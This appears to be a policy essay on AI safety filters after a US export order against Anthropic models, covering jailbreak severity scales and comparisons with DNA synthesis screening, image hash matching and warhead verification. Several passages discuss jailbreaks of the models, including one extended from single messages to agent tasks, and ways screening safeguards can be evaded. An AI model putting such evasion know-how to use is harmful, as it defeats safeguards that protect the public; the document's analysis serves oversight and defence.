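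Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applied the phrase "extraordinarily strong" to the new safeguards, but according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new ones and judged both that way. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's own testers apparently thought highly of the filter whose weakness had led to the order. The judgment and the order may be consistent, because a filter can be stronger than any before it and still be too weak for a very capable model. But since the phrase was used for both filters, it doesn't show how much the new one improved on the old one.

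### One department's decision

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that "is informed" letters, unlike licenses, don't need sign-off from other departments. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of others in the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

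The four members of Congress had asked for that analysis on June 18. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports, the names of the bodies that prepared them, and the criteria for lifting the order. It also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and offered a classified meeting if necessary. These questions would suit almost any decision based on a secret assessment of a filter. The question about other models is particularly useful because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities.

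An export attorney makes a reasonable case in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and settle the technical merits later. That would justify a few days without review, but it doesn't explain why, over the following two and a half weeks, the government published no reasons and no other department had to examine the evidence. The government could keep most of the advantage of speed by issuing a letter that expires after a week unless other departments confirm it.

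Interagency review might not have reassured everyone, because the Defense Department, which normally takes part, was in a legal dispute with Anthropic after labeling it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order. A technical opinion from a body with no stake in the dispute would have been more convincing.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

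- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

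Under the more detailed draft that Anthropic published after the models returned, assessors add the four scores and convert the total to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, they can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can never lower it.

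A jailbreak's score depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that helps a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. It would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Four days before Anthropic's announcement, the think tank CNAS proposed a different scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Its criteria are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting answers are) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the technique). All but depth roughly match Anthropic's. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. This is useful for cybersecurity, where an attack may take many steps. According to CNAS, Anthropic had reported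 that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so this one was presumably narrow, but a scale without depth would not record its extension from single messages to agent tasks.

A shared scale would probably not have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about the facts they would have scored. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak added no capability, which would make it CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. According to Sacks, it helped make a cyber weapon work, which would give it a high score.

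Because scoring stops at zero, the choice of test targets can also decide the result. If researchers tried a powerful jailbreak only on easy targets, it would appear to give no capability gain. Assessors could raise the level at their discretion, but the parties would then have to agree on the assessors. Anthropic would be a poor choice to assess its own models, and so would Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and reported the problem.

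The scale also doesn't cover when a government may withdraw a model. Anthropic proposed to use it to decide how quickly to respond, and Lutnick might have thought a medium score was enough for a recall. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Such a process would have addressed the central factual question, perhaps within days, since Anthropic tested eight models in less than three weeks while also building a new filter.

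The scale would have helped mainly by making disclosure easier. Lutnick could have published four scores, each with a one-sentence explanation, without revealing the technique. If the government had claimed a high capability gain, security experts could have asked which abilities it meant and tested whether other models had them.

Independent researchers may be able to test the scale. Anthropic's new program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but AI Frontiers notes that researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers. Several experts could separately score the same reported jailbreaks and compare their scores with Anthropic's. If the scores often differed by a level or more, the scale would need clearer definitions before any government could base a recall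 on it.

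## Screening against secret lists in other fields

DNA manufacturers, photo services and arms inspectors also have to check items against references that few people are allowed to see. For all three, researchers have designed ways for outsiders to verify part of the process without reading the reference.

### Checking DNA orders without revealing the list

Many companies that make custom DNA for biologists compare orders with a list of hazardous sequences to avoid accidentally making part of a dangerous virus. Customers want to keep their orders private because the sequences can be trade secrets. The list also needs to stay private because it could help someone get around the check.

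SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, protects both. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and hashes each one.
2. It disguises each hash with a random number and sends the result to several key servers.
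3. Each key server applies its share of a secret key and sends the result back. The company's software combines the results and removes its own disguise, which leaves a hash that nobody could have calculated without the key.
4. The software sends these keyed hashes to a database server, which holds the hazard list in the same keyed form and looks for identical entries.
5. The database server accepts the order, raises an alert or denies it. It also returns a signed, dated record of how many pieces it checked and which version of the list it used.

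An example with small numbers shows how the disguise works. Suppose a piece hashes to 3, the company's random number is 2 and the secret key is 5. The company sends 3² = 9. The key server returns 9⁵ = 59,049. The company takes the square root and gets 243, which is 3⁵. The company now has the keyed hash without knowing the key, and the key server never received the 3. The real system uses very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so neither side can work backward to the other's secret.

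The key matters because an attacker who stole a list of ordinary hashes could hash every published virus genome and look for matches. With keyed hashes, the attacker must query the key servers for every guess, and the servers limit the number of requests. No single server holds the whole key. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an attacker would have to take over three of five servers before the next key change, and the key might change every two weeks.

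The design lets scientists add a newly discovered threat without showing it to the people who run the servers. But when Baum and colleagues described the system, every hazard in the database was already public. The secret part was mainly which altered versions of each hazard the system would also recognize.

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2026), Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined the protection from outside, using the published source code and a working copy. They didn't break the cryptography, but they found that the servers never confirmed who was contacting them. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used this to get around the request limits that protect the list. SecureDNA fixed the weakness in a later version. Its team told the reviewers that it also relies on monitoring, which they could not examine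 because its code isn't public.

### Error rates in DNA screening

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made, about 67 million DNA letters in all. The system would have denied 0.41 percent of the genes. The team traced every alert and denial and found no random false alarms. By the rule of three, the true rate of such alarms is probably below one in 50,000 sequences.

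The result depends on what counts as a false alarm. Nearly two-fifths of the denied genes came from unlisted viruses closely related to the listed ones. Baum and colleagues counted these denials as correct because almost all the relatives can cause disease in people or animals. That is reasonable, but a developer of an AI filter might have described the same denials as a safety margin.

Misses are harder to measure. For a companion study, *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening*, the researchers protected nine short stretches of a virus that infects only bacteria and invited a red team to design up to 21,000 altered versions of each. They estimated from the results that their test database would block 99.999 percent of working attacks, but that figure extrapolates from one harmless virus to many dangerous ones.

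The US standards agency NIST has run a more independent test. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports how six screening tools handled 999 unlabeled sequences, 499 from regulated bacteria and viruses and 500 from harmless ones. Four developers ran the test themselves and returned their answers. NIST ran the other two tools, including SecureDNA, and published all the results without naming the tools.

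| Tool | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| B | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| C | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| D | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| E | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Tools A, D and F each missed one sequence. On 923 of the 999 sequences, no tool disagreed with NIST, and most of the other disagreements came from different definitions of a hazard or different search methods. For example, a gene that helps one bacterium cause disease may be nearly the same as a gene that harmless bacteria need to live. Of the 33 harmless sequences that at least one tool flagged, 17 came from a common laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives.

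An earlier version of one tool made many more errors, before its developer worked with the others to agree on definitions. As with BioTIER, the high scores therefore partly show that the developers and the test's creators follow similar rules.

Laird and colleagues suggest that a tool should pass if it catches at least 95 percent of the hazards and labels at least 75 percent of all sequences correctly. In a test with 200 hazards and 200 harmless sequences, a tool could pass despite missing 10 hazards and wrongly flagging 90 harmless sequences, a false-positive rate of 45 percent. This lenient standard may do little harm in DNA screening, because companies already lose time and customers when they wrongly flag orders. It would be a poor standard for an AI company that is willing to lose some biologists as customers.

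NIST plans to test the DNA companies themselves with a new set of sequences every month, since two companies can run the same tool with different settings. It will mix in unscored sequences so that companies can't tell which ones count. Monthly tests would be a clear improvement for members of the industry's main consortium, who had their screening audited only when they joined, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*.

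### Releasing a dangerous dataset in tiers

These tests all used mostly natural sequences or fairly close variants. Researchers from Microsoft and several screening organizations tested whether the tools would also recognize dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. They worked confidentially from late 2023 and published the study in *Science* in October 2025. An earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that some tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. After the developers updated their tools, the average detection rate rose to 97 percent for the sequences most likely to work.

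The 97 percent figure depends on the computer predictions the researchers used to decide which sequences were likely to work. It is also an average across tools that performed differently. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated tools on shorter sequences. Two worked well on sequences as short as 50 letters, and newer versions of the other two improved. At 50 letters, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

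Other scientists need the data to check these results, but the same data could help someone evade screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a compromise in which researchers apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, and give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each application. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, and approved researchers sign an agreement before they receive anything.

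AI companies have discussed similar tiers for their own test results, but the IBBIS arrangement includes more long-term planning. It provides for declassification when the risk falls and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes, and Microsoft funded the work with an endowment. Without such planning, researchers can lose access to a restricted dataset when the only person who can approve requests changes jobs.

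The main weakness is that the committee decides who counts as a legitimate researcher. Figures on applications and refusals would help outsiders judge whether it decides fairly, as they would for Anthropic's verification program for biologists.

### Showing that a picture is not on the list

Online services find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing users' pictures with a list of perceptual hashes. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash changes little or not at all when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The organizations that keep these lists can't publish the pictures, and they don't publish the hashes because offenders could use them to find out which pictures a service would detect.

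In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of hashes before uploading them to iCloud. Apple published the protocol, which would store a disguised copy of the list on each phone. The phone would attach an encrypted record to every uploaded photo, and Apple could read the records of matching photos only after an account passed a set number of matches. Phone owners would not learn whether any of their photos had matched.

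Most critics accepted the mathematics but objected to the trust the system required. The phone would search for whatever was on the list, so a government could press Apple or the list's keepers to add a protest poster or a banned leaflet, and phone owners would have no way to notice. Apple promised to use only hashes supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries, but critics still thought users had to trust the company too much. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

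In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) divide criticisms of hash matching against a secret list into doubts about the list and doubts about how a company runs the system. They propose three protocols that would let the public check more of the system.

The first protocol lets outside groups certify the list and lets the public verify that they did. A government wanting to add a poster to the list would then have to win over or deceive several groups. Their approval gives the most assurance if they look at the pictures themselves, since a hash alone doesn't show which picture it represents, but few groups are legally allowed to look.

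Requiring several approvals can also lower coverage. If two groups have each independently collected 80 percent of the known abuse images, a list limited to images that both groups have would cover only 64 percent. The groups could avoid most of this loss by reviewing each other's additions.

The second protocol lets a company prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. If the list is disguised by a secret key, as Apple's was, the company could apply the key to the picture's hash and prove that it had used the right key. Anyone could then confirm that the result doesn't appear in the disguised list. A newspaper could request this proof for a famous protest photograph. But the proof covers only one hash, so a different photograph of the same protest could still be on the list. The company also can't answer every request, because an offender could use the answers to learn which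 pictures are listed.

The third protocol ensures that users eventually learn if a false match exposed one of their pictures. The delay gives the company time to investigate and makes it harder for someone to test the system by uploading pictures and waiting for notices.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and compatible with existing designs, but acknowledge that technology alone can't fully remove either kind of doubt.

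### Comparing warheads without measuring them

If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each needs to know that the other is destroying real ones. Inspectors can't look inside the warheads because the designs are secret. They could connect the measuring equipment to a computer that shows only a green or red light, but then each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the computer.

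*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a comparison in which nobody records the secret measurement. *ZKPs* (2020) explains the idea with photographic film. The country that owns the warhead first exposes the film to the inverse of the image that a genuine warhead would make. When radiation then passes through an identical warhead onto the film, the two images cancel out and leave an even gray.

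The 2014 proposal uses neutron detectors instead of film:

1. The two countries agree on a reference warhead.
2. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors. Each detector starts with as many counts as the reference would leave it short of a fixed total.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use with the reference and which to use with the inspected object.
4. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds more counts.
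5. The inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows the fixed total, apart from random variation.

The invented numbers below show three detectors with a fixed total of 1,000.

| Detector | Preloaded | Added by the reference | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 380 | 620 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 410 | 960 |

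An inspector who sees 1,000 everywhere learns nothing about the warhead's shape or material. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so the fake's 1,080 is suspicious but not conclusive. With ten times as many counts, the fake would show 10,800 instead of 10,000, and since the typical variation would be 100, that difference would be conclusive. The host must also add some randomness to the preloaded counts, because otherwise the amount of variation would reveal how many neutrons had come through the object.

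A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to suit a fake warhead. But the inspector might put that set behind the reference, which would make the totals uneven. The host has a one-in-two chance of going undetected once, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of going undetected ten times in a row. An honest host also has a strong reason to preload carefully, because uneven totals would reveal something about the real warhead.

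*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes. Its detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics that someone could tamper with. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different method on stand-ins for warheads, using a beam of high-energy photons and a foil whose composition stayed hidden from the inspector. Both experiments distinguished matching objects from different ones, but neither used a real warhead.

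Even a perfect comparison shows only that an object matches the reference. If the host supplied a dummy as the reference and then presented a hundred identical dummies, they would all pass. The usual answer is to let inspectors choose the reference from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with dummies. Inspectors could also pick five warheads of the same type and compare them with each other. If a tenth of the deployed warheads were dummies, the chance of picking five dummies would be one in 100,000.

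Both sides would then have to guard the reference for years. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. The prototype combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither country has to rely only on the other's cryptography. Such records could help the two sides confirm that nobody had swapped the reference, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

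### Matching compared with judging a conversation

| What the system checks | Question it answers | What a valid check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DNA order | Is any piece identical to a listed one? | Hazards that resemble nothing on the list |
| Picture | Is its hash on the list? | Whether the listed pictures belong there |
| Warhead | Does it match the reference? | Whether the reference is real |
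| AI conversation | Would the answer help someone cause harm? | Whether the filter's judgment is right |

Two people who compare the same piece of DNA with the same list always get the same result. Accidental matches are extremely unlikely because there are about 10^18 possible sequences of 30 letters. If a list contained a billion of them, 67 million random 30-letter sequences would have only about a 6 percent chance of producing even one match. Experts judge what is dangerous when they write the list. After that, a computer only has to look for matches, and a proof can cover that entire step.

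Perceptual hashes are less reliable, because two unrelated pictures can have the same hash. Researchers produced such pairs for Apple's system soon after the company announced it. But a person can usually see at once that a match is false.

An AI filter can't work from a complete list, because people can ask the same dangerous question in countless ways, and a harmless question may use nearly the same words. The filter has to classify each new conversation. A proof can show that it ran its calculation correctly, but not that the classification was right.

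DNA screening is starting to face the same difficulty. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes current screening as a limited test for known hazards and their close variants. If AI tools learn to design harmful proteins unlike any in nature, screeners will have to predict what a sequence does. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues report that no tool for this is ready for use. Like an AI filter, a tool that predicts function could make errors that no comparison with a list would reveal.

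### Methods that AI developers could adopt

Approval by several parties would work for written criteria. British weapons experts, with whom the United States already shares some nuclear secrets, could review NNSA's indicators and sign a commitment to the version they read. For a filter that restricts AI research, the reviewers could include someone rival companies trust. Their signatures would make it harder for one company or agency to add a self-serving rule. The reviewers would also need to test the trained classifier and sign its hash.

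Proofs of exclusion would be most useful for filters that flag conversations silently. A journalist who asks about Iran's uranium stockpile can't tell whether the nuclear filter flagged the question. Anthropic could commit to its filter and prove that the filter doesn't flag any of 1,000 ordinary questions chosen by outsiders. The proof would cover only those exact questions, because a small change in wording could change the verdict. Reviewers should reject questions close to the filter's boundary, since the verdicts could help an attacker.

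Delayed notice suits the same kind of filter. A developer could wait six months and then tell users that the filter had flagged their conversation and a reviewer had cleared it. Users could compare notices, making it harder for the developer to understate the number of false flags. But the reviewer has to decide whether a flag was false, which is much harder with an ambiguous conversation than with a holiday photograph, and a user whom the reviewer wrongly considered dangerous would never get a notice.

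AI developers could also copy SecureDNA's permits. A biosafety officer can approve a laboratory for particular organisms, and the system then allows its orders for those organisms but still blocks the rest. A developer could give a similar permit to a vaccine researcher who needs detailed answers about influenza. A dishonest employee could misuse this much less than a general exemption for biology, although the filter would have to reliably recognize which organism a question is about.
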